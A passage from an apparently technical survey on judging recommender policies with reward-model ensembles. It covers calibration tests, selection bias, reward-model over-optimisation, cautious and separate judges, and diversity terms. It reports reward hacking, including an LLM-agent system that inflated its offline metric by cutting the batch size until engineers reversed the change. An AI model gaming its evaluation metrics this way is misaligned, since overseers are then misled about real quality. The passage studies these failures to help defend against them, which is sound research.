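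Suppose the hidden comedies were shown 2,000 times and clicked 100 times, for a click rate of 5%. Five ensemble members predict 8.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If predictions are normally distributed, an interval based on only five members must extend about three standard deviations, or 2.4 points, each way to have a 95% chance of containing a sixth member's prediction. The observed click rate is also uncertain, by about 1 point each way. Combining the two as the square root of the sum of their squares gives 2.6 points, so the interval runs from 5.9% to 11.1% and excludes the observed 5%.

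One miss is weak evidence, so the evaluator repeats the test with other blocks. With 20 independent blocks and accurate 95% intervals, the evaluator would expect one miss on average, and four or more would occur less than 2% of the time. The blocks need to be fairly large, because with only 50 showings in each, the observed click rates would be so uncertain that almost any ensemble would pass.

If the predictions are nearly always too high, the members share an optimistic error, and the evaluator can estimate its size. If they miss in both directions, widening the intervals may be enough. For example, when intervals have to be twice as wide to contain 19 of 20 observed rewards, it is reasonable to double them for a new policy, provided its items are at least as familiar as the hidden ones were.

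Hiding all the data from one past policy is the test closest to the actual task. The ensemble members train on the other policies' data and predict how the hidden policy compares with one that ran at the same time, so that seasonal changes affect both. This tests the ensemble's interval for the difference between two policies, which the evaluator uses to choose between them. But most services have only a few past policies with enough data, and those may resemble one another more than they resemble the new candidate.

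Hidden blocks from an ordinary log can't reveal every error the models share. If the old policy showed comedies mainly to people who like them, the observed rewards in the hidden block will come from the same favourable audience. *ROLeR* uses two of the public datasets that avoid this, the shopping dataset Coat and a music dataset from Yahoo, in which people rated both items they chose and items picked at random. Researchers could train an ensemble on the self-chosen items and count how often its intervals contain the average ratings of the randomly picked ones. Even this test would miss an error in the label itself, because the hidden data use the same label.

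## What happens when policies are optimised against the judge?

An ensemble can pass these tests and still overrate the policy that the evaluator chooses. The tests use hidden blocks and past policies that were not picked for their high predicted rewards, whereas evaluators pick new policies for that reason. A team may also train a policy to raise its score under the judge. Both practices favour policies that the judge overrates, and training has a much stronger effect.

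### Picking the highest score

Suppose a team has 100 candidate policies, each truly worth 0.36, and the judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the top-scoring policy scores about 0.41, which is 0.05 above its true value. The overstatement would be about 0.03 with ten candidates and 0.065 with a thousand. If the team puts an ordinary 95% interval around the top score, the whole interval lies above the true value 92% of the time.

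Picking the winner still makes sense if the candidates' true values differ. If those values also have a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner's score is about 0.07 above the average candidate's true value, and half of that lead is real. The team therefore gets a better policy than it would by choosing at random.

The overstatement is smaller when the candidates make many of the same recommendations, because their scores then share many of the judge's errors. If the errors in any two candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement for 100 equally good policies falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

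Scoring the winning policy again on new contexts hardly reduces the overstatement of its value, because most of the overstatement comes from errors in the reward models, and the same judge will repeat them.

To estimate the overstatement, the team has to count every version it scored, including those it discarded. Automated search can make that number large. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google in which language-model agents propose changes to a recommender, write the code, train the new version and keep it if its offline metrics improve. The system completed 41 experiments in about two days and raised NDCG@50 from 0.4796 to 0.5751. The winning version then raised user satisfaction by 3.77% in a live test, so a search guided by an offline metric can produce real improvements.

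In a separate session, however, the system raised its metrics by cutting the batch size from about 8,000 to 1,000. The recommender learns by picking out each user's actual item from all those in the batch, and the metrics depended on the same task. Suppose 1% of items outrank the right one. In a batch of 8,000, about 80 items rank above it, so it misses the top 50 and NDCG@50 is zero. In a batch of 1,000, only about ten rank above it, and NDCG@50 is 0.28. The smaller batch made the task easier without improving the model. The engineers noticed and reversed the change.

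This metric was a ranking measure, not a learned reward model, but the case is relevant to any offline judge. The system normally keeps a change only if the main metric rises and several secondary metrics stay above a threshold. If the secondary metrics use the same batches, a smaller batch would raise them too, so checking more of them would not expose the problem.

### Why training is stronger than selection

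Choosing among existing policies can exploit only the judge's errors on those policies. Training against the judge can exploit other errors too, because each update creates a new policy by changing the current one to raise its predicted reward.

Many training methods maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Chidambaram and colleagues derive for true rewards. With the judge's predictions in their place, it is

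π_new(a|x) ∝ π_start(a|x) · exp(r̂(x,a)/λ)

The prediction is the true expected reward plus an error, r̂ = r + e. The exponential therefore splits into exp(r/λ) · exp(e/λ), and the policy favours overrated items in the same way as it favours good ones. With λ = 0.05, if the judge overrates an item by 0.10, the item's probability rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, relative to an equally good item with an accurate prediction. With λ = 0.02, the factor is about 148.

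How much of the predicted gain is real depends on how the judge's errors relate to true quality. Suppose that, among the items the starting policy shows in each context, true rewards and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The predicted reward then rises by (0.03² + 0.04²)/λ and the true reward by 0.03²/λ. With λ = 0.05, the predicted gain is 0.050 and the true gain is 0.018, so users get better recommendations, but the improvement is just over a third of what the judge predicts.

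Real quality falls when the judge's largest errors occur on items worse than what the starting policy shows, which is likely in a recommender. Suppose the starting policy shows a familiar film that users rate 4.0 stars on average, and the judge predicts this correctly. The catalogue also has 10,000 obscure films that would average 3.0 stars each. The judge's predictions for these are right on average, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 stars. About 62 of these films will have predictions above 4.0, and the highest will be around 4.5. A policy trained to show the film with the highest prediction therefore scores about 4.5, while its true value falls from 4.0 to 3.0.

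In over-optimisation, which researchers also call reward hacking, the score keeps improving after real quality has stopped rising or has begun to fall. This can happen even when the judge isn't too optimistic overall. In the example, the average prediction for the obscure films is correct, but training pushes the policy towards the films whose predictions are too high.

### A comparison on four datasets

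The most direct evidence from recommenders is an experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues on MovieLens 1M, MovieLens 20M, Amazon Books and data from Netflix. They started with a generative recommender that imitates what users did next, and trained it further in four ways:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) generates recommendations and makes those with higher predicted rewards more likely, while limiting the size of each update.
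- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. Here the recommender generated two recommendations, and the reward model's scores determined which one to prefer.
- Linear reward weighting keeps imitating logged events, but gives each one a weight proportional to its observed reward.
- Exponential reward weighting, their proposed method, uses the weight exp(r/λ) instead. With λ = 1, a five-star event counts 2.7 times as much as a four-star one.

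PPO and DPO rely on the reward model during training, and the two weighting methods do not. To judge the results, the researchers generated ten recommendations from each policy in each of 10,000 contexts and averaged the reward model's predictions. That is the direct method with sampled items. They also measured NDCG@10 on held-out items with high ratings. The table shows how both measures changed:

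| Dataset | PPO: judge | PPO: NDCG@10 | DPO: judge | DPO: NDCG@10 | Exponential: judge | Exponential: NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | +15.8% | −76.8% | −12.8% | −93.0% | −4.5% | +12.3% |
| MovieLens 20M | +0.4% | −33.6% | +17.7% | −88.8% | +3.3% | +9.1% |
| Amazon Books | +4.0% | −71.3% | +13.5% | −97.6% | +1.3% | +8.5% |
| Netflix | +13.4% | −4.9% | +19.2% | −99.3% | +17.3% | +106.2% |

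The changes are relative to the original imitating recommender, except on Netflix data, where they are relative to linear weighting.

On Amazon Books, the judge's average prediction for DPO was 4.86 stars, up from 4.28. Real ratings, which are in whole stars, could average 4.86 only if at least 86% of recommendations got five stars. But the held-out book made the top ten in 0.2% of cases, down from 5.9%.

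In Chidambaram and colleagues' tables, either PPO or DPO got the highest reward-model score on each of the four datasets. An evaluator who picked the top scorer each time would have chosen a policy whose NDCG@10 was 77% to 99% below the baseline. The researchers write that PPO and DPO got the highest scores on all four datasets, but the tables support this only for Amazon Books. On MovieLens 1M, DPO scored lowest of all the policies, below the original recommender. On MovieLens 20M, PPO scored below both weighting methods, and on Netflix data it scored below exponential weighting.

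Over-optimisation can't explain all the failures. DPO on MovieLens 1M lowered the judge's score as well as NDCG, so it failed even at its training objective, perhaps because training was unstable. PPO on MovieLens 20M lost a third of its NDCG with almost no gain in score. The clearest cases of over-optimisation are PPO on MovieLens 1M and DPO on the other three datasets, where the score rose sharply while NDCG collapsed.

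The judge was also the same single model that PPO and DPO had used in training, so a high score mostly shows that training met its objective. The experiment doesn't show how an ensemble, or a reward model not used in training, would have scored these policies.

NDCG on logged high ratings is also a proxy, as the example of Mara's documentary showed, and it favours the weighting methods because they keep imitating logged behaviour. But these limitations don't easily explain such large falls, because a policy that had found much better books should still often recommend some that users chose for themselves and rated highly. Without a live test, nobody can say how much user satisfaction would have fallen.

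The judge did much better on policies that had not trained against it. The judge and NDCG@10 gave the same order in eight of the ten comparisons between the imitating and reward-weighted policies across the four datasets, but in only seven of the 26 comparisons involving PPO or DPO. Comparisons within a dataset are not independent, so these counts are only rough evidence, but they suggest that an evaluator who trusts a judge to compare ordinary candidates could be badly misled once a team starts training against it.

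Exponential weighting can't exploit a reward model's predictions for unseen items, because it uses only rewards that users gave. It can still fit noise in those rewards. When the researchers varied λ on the three public datasets, NDCG@10 peaked with λ at roughly 0.5 to 1.0 and fell on either side. A larger λ makes the policy more like plain imitation, and a smaller one puts too much weight on individual high ratings.

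Chidambaram, Xu and colleagues described an earlier version of this work on Netflix's technology blog in October 2025. They tested it on a sample of millions of users, using data from after the training period. PPO, DPO and a related method, IPO, got good reward scores but overfitted the reward model. A more conservative method, which penalises high predictions for choices outside the log, gave steadier improvements but missed some useful signal. It is unclear whether one reward model or an ensemble produced those scores, so they are not evidence for or against ensemble judges.

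### Recommendations that converge on a few items

Training a policy against a judge can do harm that barely shows up in average accuracy. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recommend products from Amazon's Beauty and Sports categories. They first trained it to imitate users' histories, then applied reinforcement learning, using scores from a frozen collaborative-filtering model as the reward. A collaborative-filtering model predicts a user's choices from patterns in many users' behaviour.

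The researchers counted how many different products the policy ranked first for at least one test user. In their main setup, the count fell from 1,317 to 837 on Beauty and from 840 to 169 on Sports, which had 19,679 test users. They call this exposure collapse. An evaluator who looked only at hit rate would have missed it on Beauty, where HR@10 went from 0.0851 to 0.0843. But for users whose held-out item was of middling popularity, hit rate fell by 9% to 56% across the two categories and two ways of encoding products.

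When the researchers used the scoring model directly to rank the catalogue for the same users, it put a wider range of products first: 3,407 on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. Reinforcement learning with random rewards left the counts almost unchanged, which suggests that training on these particular scores caused the collapse, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

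r̂(u,i) = m(i) + d(u,i)

Here m(i) is the item's mean score across many users' histories, and d(u,i) is how far this user's score differs from that mean. They then trained policies on each part separately. Subtracting the item mean and training on the remainder is called centring. They also tried standardisation, which divides the remainder by its standard deviation for that item, with a lower limit so that very small values don't inflate the result. The table gives averages over three training runs:

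| Training reward | Beauty: different top items | Beauty: HR@10 | Sports: different top items | Sports: HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 0.0851 | 840 | 0.0473 |
| Full score | 837 | 0.0843 | 169 | 0.0418 |
| Item mean only | 32 | 0.0318 | 15 | 0.0306 |
| Centred score | 1,830 | 0.0813 | 699 | 0.0433 |
| Standardised score | 1,915 | 0.0818 | 1,652 | 0.0464 |

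Training on the item mean alone left 32 top items on Beauty and 15 on Sports, so the item mean contributes to the collapse. This may be because a high item mean raises the reward for nearly every user. Updates from many users would then push the policy towards the same few products, whereas the user-specific parts push it in different directions. Training on each part separately doesn't show how much of the original collapse each one caused.

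Centring the judge's scores on each film's mean can change which film scores higher for a user. Suppose the judge predicts that Mara would give one film 4.6 stars and another 4.5, while Ben would give them 4.4 and 2.5. The first film has the higher full score for both users. Subtracting the films' means, 4.5 and 3.5, leaves centred scores of 0.1 and 1.0 for Mara, and −0.1 and −1.0 for Ben. The second film now scores higher for Mara, while the first still scores higher for Ben.

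Some films are better for nearly everyone, and centring removes that information along with any error in the item mean. This may be why centring lowered the hit rate slightly on Beauty. Centred scores are also unsuitable for estimating policy value, because a policy that shows every user the same film gets an average centred score of about zero, however good or bad the film is. A team could train on centred scores, but it would need the full predictions, or real outcomes, to compare the resulting policies.

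Making the penalty for moving away from the starting policy ten times stronger barely helped, changing the number of top items by no more than about 23 in any setting. The penalty may still have been too weak, or a policy may be able to concentrate on a few products without moving far in KL divergence.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with four designs of scoring model, two product categories and two ways of encoding products. In all 16 combinations, training on the full score reduced the number of different top items, and both corrections raised it again. All four designs learned from the same purchase histories and led to the same kind of collapse, which matters for ensembles because combining different architectures is a common way to make their members less alike.

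The researchers did not train against a combination of the four, so we can only infer what would happen with an ensemble. The item mean of an averaged score is the average of the members' item means. Averaging therefore preserves the part of the score common to all users if the members largely agree about which products score well for everyone, and it shrinks the user-specific part if they disagree more about individual users.

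Suppose the item mean and the user-specific part contribute equally to the variance of each member's scores, the members' item means are identical, and their user-specific parts have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging four members reduces the variance of the user-specific part to 62.5% of its original value. The item mean's share of the total variance then rises from 50% to 62%, so training against the ensemble could concentrate recommendations even more than training against one member. But if the members' architectures favour different products, averaging would also cancel some of the variation in item means. An evaluator can check whether they do by comparing the members' item means before using the ensemble for training.

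### How over-optimisation grows

Most measurements of how over-optimisation develops come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they optimised policies against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

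They measured how far a policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the following formula fitted the gain in the reference score:

gain = d(α − βd)

α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors erode that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was d(α − β ln d). Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, generally allowed more real improvement before the decline.

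Best-of-n selection moves away from the starting policy slowly as n grows. Its KL divergence is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d, the square root of that divergence, is 1.9 for n = 100 and 2.9 for n = 10,000. A hundred times as many samples takes the policy only about 50% further. Training has no such limit, which is another reason to worry more about it than about selection. However, these formulas describe one set of language-model experiments, and recommenders may not follow them.

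*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows that training against the most accurate judge available can backfire. The policies were language models that wrote stories, and the judges were language models that compared pairs of them. As in the 2022 experiment, a larger model served as the reference and supplied the labels for training the judges. One type of judge gave only a verdict, and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

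The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the verdict-only judges on pairs of human-written stories, at every size tested. But when the researchers trained policies against each type, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average difference in peak rating was 126 points, where a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the lower ratings.

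The same thing happened with two versions of one reasoning judge. The version from 250 training steps agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs, and it was better to train against than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories apparently doesn't measure how a judge responds to the new stories a policy produces as it learns. The same is true of the error of a recommender's reward model on logged events.

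The reference in this experiment is itself a verdict-only learned judge, so it may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies, it chose the verdict-only group's story in 42, close to an even split. The reversal is well supported under the original reference, but it may not reflect what human readers would prefer.

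A highly rated policy could still produce very repetitive writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a verdict-only judge had the same opening line. This resembles exposure collapse in recommenders, where thousands of users get the same recommendation. A judge that assesses each recommendation separately cannot detect this.

Larger judges generally led to better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy it trained. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best verdict-only judge was the largest, with 14 billion. Loosening the constraint that keeps a policy close to its starting point also helped, at least in the range tested. The peak reference rating was 1,122 with the weakest constraint and 357 with the strongest. Staying close to the starting point avoids the judge's worst errors but also gives up real improvement.

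The best time to stop training varied widely with policy size. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had their highest reference ratings near the end of about 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. More capable policies may peak earlier because they find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment does not establish this. A team that replaces its recommender with a larger one can't assume that the old number of training steps is still safe.

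## Can a cautious or separate ensemble prevent over-optimisation?

A policy trained to maximise a judge's score drifts towards the items the judge overrates. One remedy is to train on a cautious score, which is lower for items on which an ensemble's members disagree. Another is to keep a second judge out of training and use it only to evaluate the finished policy. Both work only to the extent that the judges make different errors.

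### Training on a cautious score

Suppose five members predict the chance that a user will finish each of three films. The true chance is 0.30 for all three, but the members disagree about film B and all overrate film C:

| Film | Members' predictions | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
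| C | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With a KL penalty of λ = 0.05, training multiplies each film's starting probability by exp(score/λ), apart from a common factor. Training against the fifth member alone multiplies the probability of film B relative to film A by about 735. Training on the mean multiplies it by only 7.4. Training on the lowest prediction roughly halves it, and subtracting a standard deviation has a similar effect. A film then needs a high prediction from every member to gain much probability.

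The ensemble members share an error on film C, so its probability rises 55-fold relative to film A whether the team trains on one member, the mean or either cautious score. Caution even moves probability from film B to film C, raising the ratio of C's probability to B's from 7.4 under the mean to about 99 under the lowest prediction. As training stops exploiting the errors on which members differ, shared errors make up more of the remaining error.

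There is a guarantee for cautious training, and its proof shows what it requires. Let p(π) be the penalty on a policy's score, and assume that it is at least as large as the error in that score for every policy. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalised score, then for any other policy π:

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − p(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − p(π) ≥ V(π) − 2p(π)

The first and last steps use the assumption about the penalty, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest penalised score. The chosen policy is therefore worse than any alternative by at most twice that alternative's penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, in practice, a cautious method can compete with any policy that the logs cover well, even if the logs cover other policies badly.

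The assumption fails for film C because the members' small spread doesn't reflect the error they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no rule based only on the members' scores can solve this. If every film's true value were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical, so we can't tell from them which case is real.

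The appropriate degree of caution also depends on how far training lets the policy move. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single cautious score for training with a KL penalty. For an ensemble of M members it is

−λ ln[(1/M) Σ_m exp(−r̂_m/λ)]

When λ is large, this formula gives a value close to the mean, and when λ is small, it gives a value close to the lowest prediction. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. For film B with λ = 0.05, this approximation gives 0.20 instead of 0.31 because the members disagree too much for it to be accurate.

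### Two language-model studies from 2023

The early evidence for caution came from language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a reference model with 7 billion parameters to supply the labels. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models that started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same labels and differed only in random seed. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

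They first used best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final reference score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Selecting answers by the ensemble's lowest prediction, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, produced no over-optimisation, but selecting by the mean alone led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

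Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With PPO, the two cautious scores reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited real improvement. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This supports the explanation above, since the policy without the penalty moved towards answers on which the members differed.

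Two months later, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained reward models for three tasks, using human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, human preferences between chatbot replies, and labels for whether a summary is consistent with its source. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each resulting model five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members did not.

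The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but their scores diverged on answers that a policy had optimised. The table shows best-of-n results for the largest reward models, using the mean of each ensemble. The percentages show how often a still larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the starting policy.

| Judge used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Chatbot replies, best of 32 |
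|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Pretraining the ensemble members differently helped more than scoring cautiously. For summaries, using the lowest score from the five differently pretrained members gave 88.3%, compared with 90.0% for their mean score. On this task, cautious scores were slightly better only with the smaller reward models.

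Over-optimisation persisted under reinforcement learning, most clearly with the smallest reward models. For chatbot replies, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 let the policy move further from its starting point. The reference reward fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the same-pretraining ensemble and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the different-pretraining ensemble. The drop for the different-pretraining ensemble was larger, from 1.70 to 0.64, when the policy trained on the ensemble's mean minus one standard deviation.

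Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that the ensemble members shared. About 8% of the chatbot replies in the preference data were lists, and lists were hardly more or less common among the replies people preferred than among those they rejected. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy trained for quality. When it trained for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because summaries with fewer specific claims have fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble gave these outputs high scores.

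Several differences in design probably explain why the two studies disagree:

- **Source of labels.** Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and members with different seeds may fit such noise differently, which is the kind of error an ensemble can reduce. Human preferences can contain a consistent bias, such as a liking for longer summaries, and every member learns it.
- **Measure of quality.** In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the reference model that supplied the labels also measured the results. If it had overrated long answers, long answers would have counted as better. Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the outputs themselves.
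- **Amount of search.** Selecting from 12,500 answers gives a judge's errors much more influence than selecting from 64, so caution had more to correct.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Later work supports the value of members that differ more. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which members with their own low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than small heads on a shared body. Staying close to the starting policy, another common form of caution, has had mixed results. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training of reasoning models led to more reward hacking when they later continued training online. The rewards came from an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different resample of the data. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and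 Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for an advertising bidding policy trained against a learned evaluator, with a limit on how far the policy could move from the logged data.

### Cautious recommenders

*Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation* tested a cautious policy in a simulated online shop. For each user, the policy picked the product with the highest lower bound on its predicted click rate, instead of the highest prediction. This raised the number of clicks, most clearly when the logging policy explored little, the log was small and the catalogue was large.

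In extended simulations with 250 products and no random exploration in the log, the policy that picked the product with the highest predicted reward got clicks on 1.6% of recommendations, while the reward model had predicted more than three times as many. Using a suitable lower bound instead removed the average overestimate and increased clicks by 28%, to about 2% of recommendations. When the logging policy had chosen products uniformly at random, the lower bound made predictions more accurate but hardly changed the number of clicks, because every product had similar uncertainty and subtracting a penalty left their order almost unchanged.

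These simulations tested a single model, not an ensemble. More caution always lowered the predictions but was not guaranteed to increase clicks. A real service would need outcome data to decide how much caution to apply.

### The cost to unfamiliar items

A penalty for uncertainty favours items that the log already covers well. Suppose users clicked on 10% of 10,000 showings of a popular film and 16% of 25 showings of an obscure one. The standard errors are 0.3 and 7.3 percentage points. Subtracting one standard error gives 9.7% for the popular film and 8.7% for the obscure one, so a cautious policy shows the popular film. The next log contains more showings of the popular film and none of the obscure one, so the obscure film's penalty never shrinks.

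The obscure film may really be worse, and caution protects users if it is. But *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a cautious policy avoids poorly covered options even when their true value might be high. Caution can also be the wrong choice for an entire log. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that if the logging policy rarely chose the good options, estimates of their value are highly uncertain and an optimistic rule may do better.

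In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that this drawback is severe in recommenders. The Matthew effect is the tendency of popular items to become more popular. To see whether repetition drives users away, they analysed about 322 million video interactions from KuaiRand and 1.1 billion listening events from the music service Last.fm. They measured repetition as a user's daily viewings divided by the number of different items or categories, so 20 viewings across five videos gives 4. Among similarly active users, those with more repetition were generally less likely to return the next day.

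This is a correlation, and people who were already losing interest may have explored less. It also doesn't show that caution caused the repetition. Training without caution can narrow recommendations too, as the exposure collapse on Amazon's products showed.

Their solution adds a diversity term to the cautious reward. The term is higher in contexts where the logging policy showed a wide variety of items. In *Reward Balancing Revisited*, the same term is minus the KL divergence between the logging policy and a uniform choice. For three genres, the term is −0.90 if the logging policy showed them in proportions of 95%, 5% and 0%, and −0.07 if the proportions were 50%, 30% and 20%. Because the term depends only on the context, it can't change which item is best for a single recommendation. It matters over a session because each recommendation affects the next context, so the policy can learn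 to lead users towards contexts with more varied data.

*Reward Balancing Revisited* compares several such methods in simulated sessions on Coat and KuaiRand. It also introduces its own method, R³S, which measures uncertainty by drawing repeated predictions from one diffusion model. R³S adds a second diversity term, which looks at randomly chosen earlier points in the session. The table gives the average total reward per session:

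| Method | Coat | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without a penalty (MBPO) | 71.2 | 10.9 |
| With an uncertainty penalty (MOPO) | 71.2 | 10.9 |
| With uncertainty and diversity terms (Gao and colleagues) | 71.4 | 11.9 |
| R³S | 78.2 | 14.1 |

The uncertainty penalty made no visible difference by itself. Adding the diversity term raised the reward on KuaiRand by 0.9, about the size of the reported standard deviation.

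R³S did much better, but it changed the reward model as well as the penalties. Without its diversity terms, its reward fell to 11.3 on KuaiRand and 74.2 on Coat. Replacing the diffusion model with an older design lowered the reward to 12.1 and 72.4. That replacement removes the better predictions along with the uncertainty estimate, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. The simulated sessions also seem to end early when the policy repeats categories, so the test itself would reward diversity.

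*DARLR* (Zhang et al.) keeps the diversity term and lets the uncertainty penalty change as the policy learns. None of these methods makes the reward model more accurate on obscure items, so a diversity term can increase variety without showing whether users like the recommendations.

### A judge that training never uses

A separate judge can show how much of a policy's improvement came from exploiting the training judge. The team divides its resources before training starts, and each kind of separation exposes different errors:

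| What the judges don't share | Errors it can expose | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Chance patterns in the training users' responses | Bias in what the old policy showed, and to whom |
| Time periods | Tastes and promotions specific to one period | Biases common to both periods |
| Architecture and pretraining | Wrong assumptions about which items are similar | Errors in the log and the label |
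| Label | Responses that don't reflect satisfaction, such as clicks on clickbait | Missing responses to items nobody saw |

Separate models that learn from the same logs are only partly independent, so comparing their scores can miss part of an overstatement they share. Suppose training has raised a policy's true value by 0.01 and its score by 0.06, so the training judge overstates the gain by 0.05. The second judge's errors have the same typical size, follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's. On average, the second judge will overstate the gain by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and report a gain of 0.04. The two judges will then differ by only 0.02, although the training judge's overstatement is 0.05.

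Eisenstein and colleagues measured this effect with their summarisation models. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, which represents 89% of that gain. Models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, or 76% of the gain. All these models had learned from the same preference data, so even the 76% may be too high. A prompted language model that had not trained on this data detected more over-optimisation in the policies from reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did.

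A team that wants a separate judge for a recommender should therefore use a different label and a different source of data if it can. It might train the recommender against predicted watch time and judge it by survey answers from other users. It also has to check for indirect links between the training and judging models. If both use item representations learned from the full log, they are less independent than they appear, even if they are trained on different users.

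Limiting how often the team consults the second judge also matters, because the top score overstates the winner's value more as the number of candidates grows. Afrin and Shihab show that, for a judge with no overall bias, the expected overstatement with K candidates is at most √(2v ln K), where v bounds the variance of the judge's error.

The same limit applies when the team uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the judge's errors on each new candidate still average zero or less given everything the team has seen. Training against the judge breaks this condition, because each update moves the policy towards items that the judge scores too highly.

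The safest arrangement uses one judge for training, another for choosing between versions of the policy, and a third only once, to check the final choice. If the third judge scores the policy poorly and the team revises it and tests it again with the same judge, that judge's scores have started to guide the search. The drawback of this arrangement is that each judge learns from less data and so makes larger errors.

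A team might also use a separate judge to measure the errors that the ensemble's members share. Afrin and Shihab warn that random errors in the separate judge would look exactly like a shared error in the ensemble. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.05 for the judge's errors and 0.03 for the shared error, the team would estimate the shared error's standard deviation as √(0.05² + 0.03²) = 0.058.

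Two separate judges can correct this. The team subtracts each judge's scores from the ensemble's predictions and calculates the covariance between the two sets of differences. The judges' errors cancel on average if they are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. Judges that work in different ways, such as a survey and a language model, are more likely to meet this condition than two models trained on clicks.

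### A language model as a second opinion

A prompted language model doesn't learn from the service's logged rewards, so it may make different errors from the ensemble. Penha, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?*, tested this idea at Spotify. They gave GPT-5 details of up to 1,000 films that a person had rated and asked it to predict, on a scale from 0 to 7, the person's interest in another film. They compared its predictions with the interest that 51 people had stated in films suggested by various recommenders.

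The researchers then ranked 14 recommenders using each set of labels. The ranking based on the language model's predictions had a Kendall's τ of 0.87 with the ranking based on people's stated interest when the model made 100 predictions per person, and 0.56 when it made ten. A ranking based on withheld ratings had a τ of 0.33 with the stated-interest ranking. The language model was much less reliable on individual films. Given a film that interested the person and one that didn't, it scored them in the right order 56% of the time, tied them 26% of the time and reversed them 18% of the time.

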